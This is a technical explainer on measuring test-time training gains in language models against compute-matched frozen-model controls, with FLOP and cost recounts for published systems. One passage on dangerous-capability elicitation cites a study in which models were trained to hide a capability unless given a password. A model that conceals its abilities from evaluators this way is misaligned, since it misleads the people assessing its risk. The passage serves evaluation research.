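# Compute-matched controls for test-time training gains in capability scores

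## What test-time training does and why its score needs a control

Test-time training (TTT) changes a machine-learning model's weights during the test itself. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its outputs. Ordinarily, a developer finishes training a language model before testing it, and the weights stay fixed, or "frozen", throughout the test. Under TTT, an evaluator briefly trains the model on material from the task at hand, and the adapted model then answers. This often raises the score, but it also uses more computation ("compute") than a single attempt by a frozen model, and the frozen model might also have improved with the extra compute. Attributing the gain to the training therefore requires a control run that uses the same amount of compute but leaves the weights unchanged.

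### Training on a single task

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles, is a simple case. Each puzzle shows two to seven worked examples, each a pair of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. Suppose a puzzle has three worked examples, A, B and C, and the rule is to mirror the grid. A frozen model reads all three in its prompt and writes an answer.

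*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) turns such examples into a small training set. In the case above, the method hides the output of C, shows the model A and B, and trains it to produce C's output, which the puzzle supplies. It then does the same with B and with A. It makes more exercises by reordering the examples, flipping and rotating the grids, and swapping the colours, up to 250 per puzzle. The training never uses the answer to the test grid.

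Training proceeds by gradient steps. A quantity called the loss, L, measures how badly the model does on an exercise. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct output, so a confident right answer has a loss near zero. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, gives for each weight the direction and steepness of the change in L when that weight grows slightly. One gradient step moves every trainable weight a little way downhill:

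φ_new = φ_old − α ∇L(φ_old)

Here φ denotes the trainable weights, and the learning rate α sets the size of each step. After several of these steps on the mirror puzzle, the model assigns more probability to mirrored grids than before.

Storing a separate copy of billions of weights for every puzzle would be impractical, so recent studies usually train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and the model computes with W + BA, where training changes only the two narrow matrices B and A. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 32, in which B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, adds about 262,000, or 1.6%. This mainly saves memory. Each gradient step still has to run the exercise forward through the whole model and carry the error signal back, so compute does not shrink in proportion to the number of trained weights.

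Akyürek and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each puzzle and returned to the original weights before the next one. This reset is the usual practice, and it means that training has to be repeated for every task. They tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which they had already fine-tuned on synthetic puzzles, on 80 ARC puzzles. TTT raised its accuracy from 5% to 29%.

Many tasks come without worked examples, so the training material must come from elsewhere, such as the prompt's own text. In an older technique called dynamic evaluation, the model trains on the opening of a passage by predicting each next word before moving on to the rest.

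When a program can grade attempts, a model can train on its own scored attempts. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, write fast code for graphics processors. At each of 50 steps, the model produced 512 rollouts, or complete attempts at the task. A timer scored the programs, and one gradient step then made programs like the fastest ones more probable. This is reinforcement learning on a single problem, and it cost roughly $500 per problem.

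Test-time training can also use unscored attempts. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected eight written solutions to a problem from other models and trained a LoRA adapter to predict their text, without indicating which solutions were right. The adapted model then solved the problem from the question alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe another method, TTRL, which treats the most frequent answer among the attempts as if it were correct and rewards the model for agreeing with it. TTRL trains on a whole test set together, whereas test-time training usually starts afresh for each question.

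### How a frozen model spends extra compute

A frozen model cannot update its weights to learn from a task, but it can work on the task for longer. The simplest way is best-of-n, which samples n independent rollouts and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. The scorer may be a unit test, a timer or a reward model (a second model trained to grade answers). If each rollout succeeds with probability p and the scorer always recognises a success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that solves a task in 2% of its attempts will therefore solve it about 64% of the time with 50 attempts, without any change to the model.

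Majority voting needs no scorer. The evaluator samples several attempts and returns the most frequent final answer. This works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if it appears in fewer than half of the attempts. When the model produces a particular wrong answer most often, sampling more attempts makes the vote more likely to return that answer.

Longer reasoning uses the compute on one attempt. The model writes more intermediate steps, and may check or revise them, before it answers. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) recommends longer reasoning when a model can improve a solution step by step, and repeated sampling when there are diverse complete answers to choose from.

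State reuse is a form of search that starts a new attempt from an earlier good solution instead of from scratch. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' version, the system stores past solutions with their scores and picks the next starting point from among them, favouring high scorers but sometimes choosing weaker ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for mathematical and programming problems, combines a frozen model with a more elaborate search of this kind.

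These methods can change scores considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, varied how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) an agent could use. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software-engineering tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model plateaued within its usual budget. Because the effect varies between benchmarks, an evaluator cannot subtract a standard allowance for compute from a TTT score and has to run the frozen model on the same tasks.

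### The confound and the three questions it hides

The least informative comparison is between the adapted model's score and a frozen model's score from a single attempt. The two differ in both weights and compute budget, so the gap between their scores can't be attributed to either one alone. In the ARC case, Akyürek and colleagues trained the adapted model on up to 250 exercises per puzzle, then ran it on several transformed versions of the test grid and took a vote among the results. A frozen model that answers once gets neither the training nor the vote, and voting alone might close some of the gap.

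Three questions tend to merge here:

- **Is the score higher at all?** The comparison is with the frozen model as people would normally run it.
- **Is it higher than equal compute would buy?** The comparison is with a frozen model that spends the same total, weight updates included.
- **Is the gain due to learning from the task?** The comparison is with a system that matches the adapted one as closely as possible but lacks the relevant training material, or lacks the updates themselves.

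Wu and colleagues compared test-time training (TTT) with voting on problems where only a minority of the eight input solutions were right. Voting among the eight scored 22.7%, and TTT on the same eight scored 35.4%. But voting had used only about two-thirds as much compute as TTT, so they extended the vote to 18 solutions, which used one and a half times as much compute as the TTT run. Voting then scored 22.6%, almost the same as before.

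That result is weaker evidence than it appears, because Wu and colleagues selected problems on which at most three of eight solutions were correct, which nearly guarantees that voting does badly. They also trained the adapter's starting point on thousands of other mathematics problems, and their count of compute per test question excludes that training. The comparison makes extra voting an unlikely explanation for the gain on those problems, but it doesn't show what other uses of the same compute would have achieved.

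To test whether the model was learning from the eight solutions jointly, Wu and colleagues trained a separate adapter on each, had the eight adapted models answer separately, and took a vote. The material and training compute were the same, but accuracy fell by 10.3 points. Training on repetitions of the question or without solutions to the problem at hand did even worse. Accuracy evidently depended on both what the model trained on and whether it trained on all of it together.

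Other studies also vary the training material. *TEMPO* (2026), a study of TTT for reasoning models, compared training on unlabelled test questions with continued training on the old labelled data, and attributed the gap to the test questions. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. It included a compute-matched run that trained only on data from before the test, and concluded that extra compute did not explain the gain.

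Such controls are good evidence about learning. But both arms update their weights, so the comparison doesn't show how a frozen model would have performed with the same compute. A paper can accurately call such a control compute-matched without testing whether test-time training beats a frozen model at equal compute.

A model may also learn something real from a task but gain less from it than a frozen model would have gained from a longer search. Or an adapted system may outperform a frozen one for a reason unrelated to its weight updates. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared their system with best-of-n at the same number of rollouts, 25,600. This matches samples but not compute, because the adapted system also spends compute on gradient steps. More importantly, the adapted system reused earlier solutions, while every best-of-n rollout started from scratch. In one of the code-speed tasks,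 they turned training off but kept the reuse of earlier solutions. The frozen model achieved most of the improvement, although the full system's code was clearly faster still. A reader who saw only the best-of-n baseline would credit training with much of the improvement that came from search.

Early work on language models judged test-time training by a different measure, model size. *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (Hardt and Sun, 2024) retrieved up to 50 similar texts from the Pile, a large public collection of text, for each test passage. The model took one gradient step on each retrieved text, or more if the text was too long to process at once, and its weights were reset after each test passage. This considerably narrowed the gap between a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters and a frozen GPT-Neo model more than ten times larger.

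Hardt and Sun also tried putting the retrieved text into the prompt of a larger GPT-2 model without training on it. They measured bits per byte, where lower is better. The prompt alone reduced it from 1.07 to 1.06, while training reduced it to 0.85. This is a useful early check on whether access to the text explains the gain, though the prompt could include only as much text as fit in the model's short context window. Hardt and Sun acknowledged that TTT greatly increases the compute needed for each prediction, but they did not run a frozen model at equal compute. Their comparison with GPT-Neo is also confounded by training data, since GPT-Neo had trained on the whole Pile and GPT-2 had not.

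### Why an assessor needs the answer

Before a developer releases an advanced model, its staff or an outside body may test whether the model can help with, say, a cyberattack. Trying to bring out the most a model can do in such a test is called elicitation, and test-time training (TTT) is a candidate method for it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for strong elicitation from developers who sign its safety and security chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code's examples of elicitation measures include both adapting test-time compute and fine-tuning, so an assessor may have reason to use either, or both at once.

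There is some reason to expect weight updates to reveal capabilities that prompting misses. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. This is only indirect evidence about TTT, because the experiment used deliberately locked models and ordinary fine-tuning. It also complicates the question of whether TTT produces learning, since a few gradient steps may unlock an ability the model already had instead of teaching it a new one. Either kind of gain counts for an assessor who wants to know what someone could do with the released system.

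If the assessor only wants to know whether the system can perform a dangerous task at all, a success under TTT is informative even without a control. The control helps the assessor work out who could repeat that success. If a frozen model reaches the same score with the same compute, anyone who can query the model and pay for the compute can reach it too, and withholding the weights or closing a fine-tuning service will not prevent this. If the adapted model reaches that score but the frozen model fails to at every budget the assessor can test, access to training needs to be guarded, and an assessment that only raised the token limit would have understated the risk.

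TTT also complicates comparisons between models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes assessments that infer a new model's risk by comparing its scores with those of an earlier model already judged safe enough to release. If the new model had TTT and the old one had a single frozen attempt, the difference in scores reflects the testers' effort as well as the model's ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim which omits the elicitation behind it is a claim about a testing configuration. For a TTT score, that configuration includes the weight updates and the compute they used.

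## Choosing what the frozen model may do with the same budget

A frozen model's score at a given compute budget depends on how it uses that compute. *TTHE* (2026) reports an extreme case on BIRD, a benchmark in which models answer questions by writing database queries. A frozen model with a fixed procedure answered 12% of the questions correctly, and voting over ten runs per question raised this to 16%. When the system instead rewrote the procedure around the model during the test, without changing the weights, it answered 50% correctly. The rewriting needed extra model calls to propose and judge new procedures, so the 16% and 50% results used different budgets. Still, an adapted model that scored 40% would be well ahead of the frozen model with voting but behind the one with the rewritten procedure.

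### What each frozen arm rules out

Each side of a comparison is called an "arm". The table lists the main frozen arms, roughly from weakest to strongest. The right-hand column gives the explanation for the gain that an evaluator can rule out if the adapted model still scores higher at the same total compute.

| Frozen arm | What the model does | Explanation ruled out if the adapted model still wins |
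|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | Answers once | None that involves compute, because this arm leaves the extra budget unspent |
| Majority voting | Answers many times and returns the most frequent answer | The gain comes from averaging out random errors |
| Best-of-n | Answers many times and lets a scorer choose | The gain comes from having more attempts to choose from |
| Longer reasoning | Works for longer on one answer | The gain comes from more working-out before answering |
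| Same material in the prompt | Reads what the adapted model trained on | The gain comes from seeing the material, whether or not the model trains on it |
| Search with state reuse | Starts new attempts from earlier good solutions | The gain comes from building on earlier progress |

A stronger arm does not necessarily test what the arms in the rows above it test. For instance, search with state reuse doesn't test whether reading a retrieved document would have been enough.

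*k-server-bench* (2026), a benchmark built around an open conjecture in computer science, uses best-of-n to measure what extra sampling achieves without refining earlier attempts. Refinement can improve results considerably. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a frozen GPT-5 proposed improvements to nanoGPT, a small program for training language models. One arm sampled up to 240 independent ideas, and the other sampled three rounds of 80, using the results of earlier rounds. The two performed similarly in the first round, after which the arm using earlier results led.

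Weight updates appear to add less when the frozen model is also allowed to search. *Policy of Thoughts* (2026) tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The model scored 27.4% with a single attempt, 37.1% with a frozen tree search, and 49.7% when the search also updated a LoRA adapter. The gain is 22.3 points over the single attempt but 12.6 over the frozen search. The 12.6 points would be a matched-compute gain only if the frozen search had also received the compute that the updates used.

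The ranking of frozen-model methods depends on the task. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of using test-time compute on competition mathematics. Repeatedly revising one answer worked better on easier problems, while independent attempts or a tree search worked better on harder ones. Choosing the method according to difficulty outperformed best-of-n with about a quarter of the compute. However, that budget excluded the 2,048 answers sampled per question to estimate difficulty. In a matched comparison, if a frozen arm chooses its method for each question, the compute used to choose must count toward its budget.

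A best-of-n arm also needs attempts that the frozen model produced independently. *EvoFlux* (2026), which searches for good sequences of tool calls, drew its best-of-n candidates from the pool that its search had generated. With 18 candidates, the search scored 3.94 and best-of-n scored 3.91. *EvoFlux* acknowledges that this comparison does not show how independently generated candidates would score. A TTT study that did the same would give the frozen arm attempts that the adapted model had written.

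### Equal access to information

Two arms can use the same compute and still differ in the information they receive about the task. If only the adapted arm sees a scorer's grades, its gain may come entirely from the grades rather than the weight updates. The frozen model should therefore have access to any information the adapted model receives before it answers, and may use it in whatever way works best without updating its weights.

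If the test-time training method uses a scorer, the frozen model should get at least as many calls to it, of the same kind and with the same time limit. The frozen model uses no compute on updates, so it can usually produce more attempts, and those attempts need grading too. If the scorer is a program that takes little compute, the evaluator can count that compute toward the budget and let the number of calls grow with the number of attempts. If calls are scarce, as with laboratory measurements, both arms should get the same number. The frozen model can then use its remaining compute to reason longer or to screen its attempts before submitting them.

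A frozen model's score depends on the kind of calls it may make as well as the number. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) sampled 64 programs per task from a frozen gpt-oss-120b on five GPU tasks, and counted a task as solved if the chosen program was correct and faster than the reference. Picking at random among the correct programs solved 59% of tasks, picking the one in which the model was most confident solved 50%, and picking by measured run time solved all of them. Only the information used for choosing differed. The percentages are rough because there were only five tasks and two runs, but a frozen arm without the timer would clearly have been a poor control for an adapted arm that trained on speed.

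Barnes also compared best-of-n with TTT, giving both 320 rollouts and the same scorer, but the headline scores are not directly comparable. TTT's 30.6% is the share of samples that succeeded, whereas best-of-n's 90% is the share of tasks with at least one success among 64 samples. The frozen model succeeded on 53.3% of samples, so it still leads TTT, but by much less.

A theoretical result helps explain why unequal access to a scorer can decide a comparison. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) analysed two ways of fine-tuning a model to use a budget of H tokens per problem. The first trains the model to imitate n correct solutions from an expert, without grades, while the second uses grades on n of the model's own attempts. An attempt's grade is the number of tokens left in the budget when it reaches a correct solution,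 or zero if it never does, so quicker solutions get higher grades.

In the worst case, the method without grades falls short of a good expert by at least an amount proportional to H/√n. The graded method falls short by at most an amount proportional to H/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. If n grows in proportion to H, the shortfall without grades grows like √H, while the shortfall with grades stays roughly constant. Quadrupling the token budget then doubles the gap between the methods.

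The result holds only if the original model's solutions to a problem vary widely in how many tokens they need and a fair share of its attempts score well above its own average. Unlike imitation, a method that uses grades can distinguish the better solutions among many different correct ones, provided the model already produces some good attempts to identify.

Both methods in the theorem update weights, so the theorem does not rank TTT against frozen models. However, one of Setlur and colleagues' experiments, on competition mathematics, compared best-of-n sampling from a frozen model, using a trained scorer, with a model fine-tuned on search transcripts and given no scorer. Best-of-n used test-time compute about eight times as efficiently. The exception was the problems with the least varied solutions, where the fine-tuned model was about two points ahead, which fits the theory.

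Access to a scorer also affects how frozen arms compare with each other. Let Δ be the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most common wrong answer. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that, when Δ is positive, majority voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples to find the correct answer, while best-of-n, which uses a scorer to select an answer, needs only about 1/Δ. For Δ = 0.05, that is roughly 400 samples against 20, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

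If a study trains on scorer feedback and uses majority voting as its frozen arm, it may report a gain even when the updates contributed nothing, and adding more votes may not correct this. Conversely, a model that trains on unlabelled text may look worse than it is when compared with a best-of-n arm that can check answers.

The same rule applies to other kinds of material:

- Worked examples belong in the frozen model's prompt. They can also serve as a scorer, because a model that writes its rule as a program can run it on the examples and discard rules that fail.
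- If the adapted model trains on augmented copies, such as flipped and rotated puzzles, the frozen model should be able to answer those copies, undo the changes and vote.
- Retrieved text goes into the prompt. If it exceeds the context window, the frozen model can read it in parts and take notes.
- If other models wrote attempts for the adapted model to train on, the frozen model should be able to read them and count them as votes.

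Starting material, such as an initial program or hints, also gives a model information. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) had frozen models write programs for three mathematical problems. Removing the starting program and task-specific hints made no difference to the best score on circle packing, where the aim is to fit 26 circles into a square. Removing the starting program substantially lowered the score on Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, which asks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of its complement. Since an evaluator can't know in advance whether the starting material will affect the score, both arms should receive the same material.

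### Separating weight updates from search

Many TTT systems for scored tasks combine weight updates with state reuse. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' system does both, and most of its gain on one code-speed task remained when they turned training off. A two-by-two design separates their effects by running all four combinations. S(u, r) is the score, where u is 1 if the weights update and r is 1 if the search reuses earlier solutions. S(0, 0) is best-of-n, S(0, 1) is frozen search, S(1, 0) is training in which every attempt starts from scratch, and S(1, 1) is the full system.

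In the following invented example, all four systems spend the same total compute, and each score is the percentage of tasks solved.

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Earlier solutions reused |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 40 | 62 |
| Updated weights | 52 | 66 |

The full system gains 66 − 40 = 26 points over best-of-n and 66 − 62 = 4 points over frozen search. Only the comparison with frozen search holds the search method fixed.

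The main effect of an ingredient is its average contribution over the two settings of the other:

Main effect of updates = ½[(52 − 40) + (66 − 62)] = 8

Main effect of reuse = ½[(62 − 40) + (66 − 52)] = 18

These always add up to the full gain over best-of-n, here 26. The interaction measures how much the benefit of updates changes when reuse is present:

Interaction = (66 − 62) − (52 − 40) = −8

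A negative interaction means that the ingredients' benefits overlap. In this example, updates add 12 points when the model has no other way to build on its attempts, but only 4 when it can already start from its best solutions. A positive interaction would mean that training works better when the search supplies good starting points. Scores close to the maximum can also produce a negative interaction because they leave little room to improve.

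The 4-point difference is the relevant one for an evaluator who wants to know whether TTT beats a good frozen system. The 8-point main effect is an average that includes a comparison with best-of-n, which nobody would choose if frozen search were available. Because compute is equal across the table, the 4 points already account for the attempts the model lost by using compute for updates.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, published a table of this kind, although they crossed weight updates with a written memory. All four of their systems reused earlier solutions. In the two with memory, the model also took notes every second round on what had failed and which ideas had raised the score, and used them in later attempts. One task was to construct a function that gives as high a lower bound as possible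 on a mathematical constant. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.9448 with neither updates nor memory, 0.9472 with updates alone, 0.9492 with memory alone and 0.9441 with both. Updates raised the score by 0.0024 without memory and lowered it by 0.0051 with memory, an interaction of about −0.0075. The minimum-overlap problem showed the same pattern.

The negative interaction is tentative because these differences are tiny, the table gives a single score for each combination, and Liu and colleagues took the updates-only score from Yuksekgonul and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning that system. Extra compute doesn't explain why memory alone beat updates alone. The memory system made additional calls to write and consult its notes, but it still used about 83% less compute in total than TTT on this task.

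Beck and colleagues ran a second test with a much simpler form of reuse. Their frozen-model method, Hill Sampling, keeps the best program so far and asks the model to edit it. For weight updates they used evolution strategies, which add random noise to the weights, score the resulting models and move the weights towards the better ones. On the minimum-overlap problem, these updates did worse than repeated sampling when there was no reuse, and did not improve on Hill Sampling when added to it. Both arms had the same number of completions, so the frozen model did at least as well without any extra completions to match the compute used for the updates. The gradient-based training used in most TTT studies could behave differently from evolution strategies.

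Beck and colleagues also ran a control with the learning rate set to zero, which kept the random noise in the weights but removed the learning. On circle packing, learning improved the average program, but the best program came from the run without learning. Without this control, they could have credited training with a benefit that came from noisy weights. The choice between scoring the average attempt and the best one also matters, because updates can improve one while worsening the other.

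When a system contains several models, the frozen version should keep everything except the updates. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a small model learns during the test to write guidance, which a larger frozen model follows. One of its controls freezes the small model and leaves the larger one in place. Removing the guidance would have mixed the benefit of learning with the benefit of having any guidance.

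### How strong the frozen arm has to be

One frozen arm is enough if it matches the adapted model's score with equal compute and equal information. This holds even if the arm is only best-of-n, since a stronger arm could only strengthen the case against the updates. One arm may also be enough for a narrow claim. For a developer deciding whether to leave training on in an existing system, the right control is that system with training off.

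To claim that TTT reaches scores a frozen model can't reach for the same compute, an evaluator needs to compare it with the strongest known frozen method that suits the task. Beating best-of-n does not establish this. An assessor needs the same comparison when judging whether people without access to training could reproduce a dangerous result.

The stronger method also has to run properly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared their system with OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, using the same number of samples for each. But OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many attempts hit the context limit before the model finished. The researchers disclosed this and left the prompts unchanged to stay faithful to the original. This is a fair test of OpenEvolve as released, but it probably understates what search with a frozen model could have done, so each method needs its own tuning.

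One could object, with some justification, that no adapted model can ever pass the test because someone can always build a stronger frozen arm. Beck and colleagues cite a comparison of many search systems by Gupta and colleagues (2026), which found that no single system was best. Beck and colleagues also found that a very simple search could match or beat more elaborate variants, including some that showed the model several earlier programs at once. A complicated frozen arm is therefore not necessarily a strong one, and an evaluator who tries ten methods may still miss the best.

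But the objection only rules out the claim that no frozen method could ever reach the score. An evaluator can still establish that TTT beat particular frozen methods at a stated budget. Later work can overturn that conclusion by finding better frozen methods, but it can also improve the adapted systems. To keep the comparison from changing after the results are known, the evaluator can choose the frozen methods before seeing the adapted model's score, and include at least the same system without updates and the best published alternative.

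Equal access also limits how far researchers may strengthen the frozen arm. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, Beck and colleagues' frozen search reached about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. In a separate run, they switched models, removed the starting code, gave programs more time and told the model that the best known solutions were sparse sets spread over a very large range. The score rose to 99%, but they left this result out of their main table because the hint added knowledge about the task. As a control for TTT, such a run would be fair only if the adapted model had received the same hint.

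## Counting the compute on both sides

To give a frozen arm the same compute budget as an adapted one, an evaluator needs a common unit for sampling and weight updates. Matching the number of attempts, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues and Barnes did, leaves out the compute used by the updates. Floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs, can measure both sampling and updates. With a few rules, an evaluator can usually estimate FLOPs from a paper's description of its method.

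### FLOPs per token

A language model uses most of its compute to multiply lists of numbers by matrices of weights. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, which turns tokens into predictions, therefore takes about 2N FLOPs per token, where N is the number of weights involved. Reading a prompt token and generating a new one each take one forward pass.

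Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. Doubleword, a company that runs open models for customers, lists gpt-oss-120b with 117 billion weights, of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token. N counts only the active weights, so a forward pass takes about 10.2 billion FLOPs per token, although all 117 billion weights still have to fit in memory.

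Training adds a backward pass. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to y. The backward pass computes two products:

Gradient for the layer's input = Wᵀδ

Gradient for the layer's weights = δxᵀ

The backward pass does two matrix multiplications for each weight matrix W. One carries the error signal back to the previous layer, and the other computes how to change W. Each takes about two FLOPs per weight, or 2N per token for a model with N weights. With another 2N for the forward pass, full training takes about 6N FLOPs per token. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also uses 6N per token for training and 2N for a forward pass.

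A LoRA adapter leaves W fixed, so training doesn't need the gradient for W. The error signal still has to be backpropagated through W, because the adapters in earlier layers need it. LoRA training therefore takes about 4N FLOPs per token plus a little for the adapter itself, about a third less than full training.

The backward pass also needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, known as activations. On long texts these can exceed the available memory, so many training setups discard most of them and rerun the forward pass when they are needed. This adds at most 2N, which brings LoRA training to about 6N and full training to about 8N. Applying the gradient takes only a few FLOPs per trained weight and happens once per step, so it is negligible when a step covers millions of tokens.

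The rules so far leave out attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with the tokens before it. For a token with t predecessors, each layer spends about 2dt FLOPs on the comparisons and another 2dt on combining the results, where d is the width of the attention. For a model with ℓ layers:

Attention in a forward pass = 4ℓdt FLOPs per token

Take a model with eight billion weights, 32 layers and an attention width of 4,096. After 1,000 tokens, attention adds about 0.5 billion FLOPs to the 16 billion that the weights require. After 19,000 tokens it adds about 10 billion. (Some models limit certain layers to a window of recent tokens, and in those layers t stops growing at the window's length.)

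LoRA doesn't reduce the compute used for attention, because attention multiplies activations by other activations, and both need gradients. Training therefore takes three times the compute of the forward pass for attention, whether or not the weights are fixed. As the text gets longer, the compute for LoRA training gets closer to that of full training.

### Recounting TTT-Discover's budget

TTT-Discover, built by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, is a good test of these rules because its paper gives the necessary numbers. The system made 25,600 attempts, which averaged about 3,000 prompt tokens and 16,000 generated tokens each. It took one gradient step on each whole batch of 512 attempts, so the simplest assumption is that it trained on every attempt once.

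Tokens = 25,600 × 19,000 = 486.4 million

Sampling at 2N per token = 5.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

Training at 4N per token = 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

Training at 6N per token = 14.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

TTT-Discover used a LoRA adapter, so 4N is the natural figure, and 6N applies if the training code recomputed activations. The total is three times the sampling cost in the first case and four times in the second. The size of the model cancels out:

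Matched frozen attempts = 25,600 × (2N + 4N) / 2N = 76,800

Matched frozen attempts = 25,600 × (2N + 6N) / 2N = 102,400

The best-of-n baseline had 25,600 attempts, which took a quarter to a third of the full system's compute. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also matched attempts in the code-speed run with training turned off, so searching with the frozen model used far less compute than the full system. This search still achieved most of the improvement.

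The extra attempts can matter a lot when success is rare. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, the chance of at least one success is 23% with 25,600 attempts, 54% with 76,800, and 64% with 102,400. More attempts are more likely to change the result on the minimum-overlap problem, where best-of-n came close, than on the code-speed task, where it finished far behind.

TTT-Discover's training objective includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. Computing it requires the original model's probability for every generated token, which takes another forward pass. This raises the multipliers from 3 and 4 to about 4 and 5, or up to 128,000 attempts by the frozen model. Counting attention would also raise the multipliers. If it adds 25% to a forward pass, the LoRA multiplier without the penalty rises from 3 to 3.2.

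Shared prompts have a similar effect. The attempts came in groups of 64 with the same prompt, so a server can process the prompt once and store the result. Sampling then takes about 16% less compute. Training still processes the prompt with every attempt, unless the training code shares that work too. Without the penalty, the multipliers become 3.4 and 4.6.

Training on fewer attempts lowers the multiplier. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended TTT-Discover with an exploration bonus and dropped any group whose attempts all had the same reward, since equal rewards give no reason to prefer one attempt over another. If the system trains on a fraction f of its attempts, the LoRA multiplier is 1 + 2f. Dropping a quarter of the attempts would reduce it from 3 to 2.5, equivalent to 64,000 frozen attempts.

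Feng and colleagues also warn that 25,600 is the configured number of attempts, which a run may not reach. Their rule for choosing starting points can return fewer than the eight needed for a full step, so the actual count has to come from the logs. They add that runs with equal numbers of attempts can still differ in tokens, time and training compute. Their own method is an example, because it makes an additional forward pass to record the model's internal states. By the rules above, it uses roughly a quarter more compute per trained attempt than the same system without the bonus, although both have the same nominal budget.

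A recount from averages is enough to show that a published baseline had too little compute. For a new comparison, the evaluator should log the tokens each arm reads, generates and trains on. Training can make a model's attempts longer or shorter, so the two arms may not both average 19,000 tokens per attempt.

### The same budget in dollars

Yuksekgonul and colleagues put the cost of a run at around $500 on Tinker, a service that trains and runs models remotely. Tinker charges separate per-token rates for reading prompts, generating tokens and training. Sundial's *Tinker Training Cost Calculator*, a third-party tool, lists the rates as of January 5, 2026, the month the paper appeared. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, the provider's own list, has more recent rates. The table applies both sets of rates to the token counts above.

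| Work | Million tokens | January 2026 rate per million | January 2026 cost | Later rate per million | Later cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 76.8 | $0.18 | $14 | $0.33 | $25 |
| Generating | 409.6 | $0.44 | $180 | $0.84 | $344 |
| Training | 486.4 | $0.52 | $253 | $0.737 | $358 |
| Total | | | $447 | | $728 |
| Frozen attempts for the same total | | | about 59,000 | | about 50,000 |

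The January total is about a tenth below the paper's figure of "around $500". If Tinker charged the forward pass for the drift penalty as prompt reading, it would add $88 and bring the total to $535. The paper's figure is therefore consistent with the published rates.

Matching dollars gives the frozen arm fewer attempts than matching FLOPs does. The dollar-matched number fell from 59,000 to 50,000 between the two price lists, for the same computation, because the rate for generating rose by 91% and the rate for training by only 42%. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) describes a price increase on July 17, 2026, that probably accounts for part of the change.

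Hardware efficiency explains much of the difference between dollars and FLOPs. On the later list, generating a token costs two and a half times as much as reading one, though both take about 2N FLOPs. Generating also costs slightly more than training, even though training takes two or three times as many FLOPs. When a model reads or trains on a text, all the tokens can pass through a layer together, so the chip loads each weight from memory once and uses it many times. Within an attempt, the model has to generate one token at a time because each token depends on the last, so the chip may spend more time loading weights than calculating with them.

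Running many attempts in parallel spreads the loading over more tokens. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* estimates the cost of running that model on one of Nvidia's large server systems. A million tokens cost $0.090 with about 60 simultaneous requests and $0.028 with about 1,178, although the number of FLOPs is nearly the same.

The frozen arm's samples can also come from another provider. Doubleword lists gpt-oss-120b at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for immediate answers, and about half that for answers within 24 hours. At those prices, $728 would buy about 72,000 immediate attempts or 144,000 delayed ones. The delay hardly matters for best-of-n, which can submit all its attempts together, but a search that builds on earlier solutions over 50 rounds could wait up to 24 hours for each round.

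Adapted models are harder to run on shared hardware. A server can batch requests from many users if they all use the same frozen weights. If each user has different weights, the server must apply a separate adapter to each request or, if training changed every weight, hold a separate copy of the whole model for each user. LoRA reduces this problem. *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article about Tinker, explains that LoRA lets several training runs share one pool of hardware, which reduces costs.

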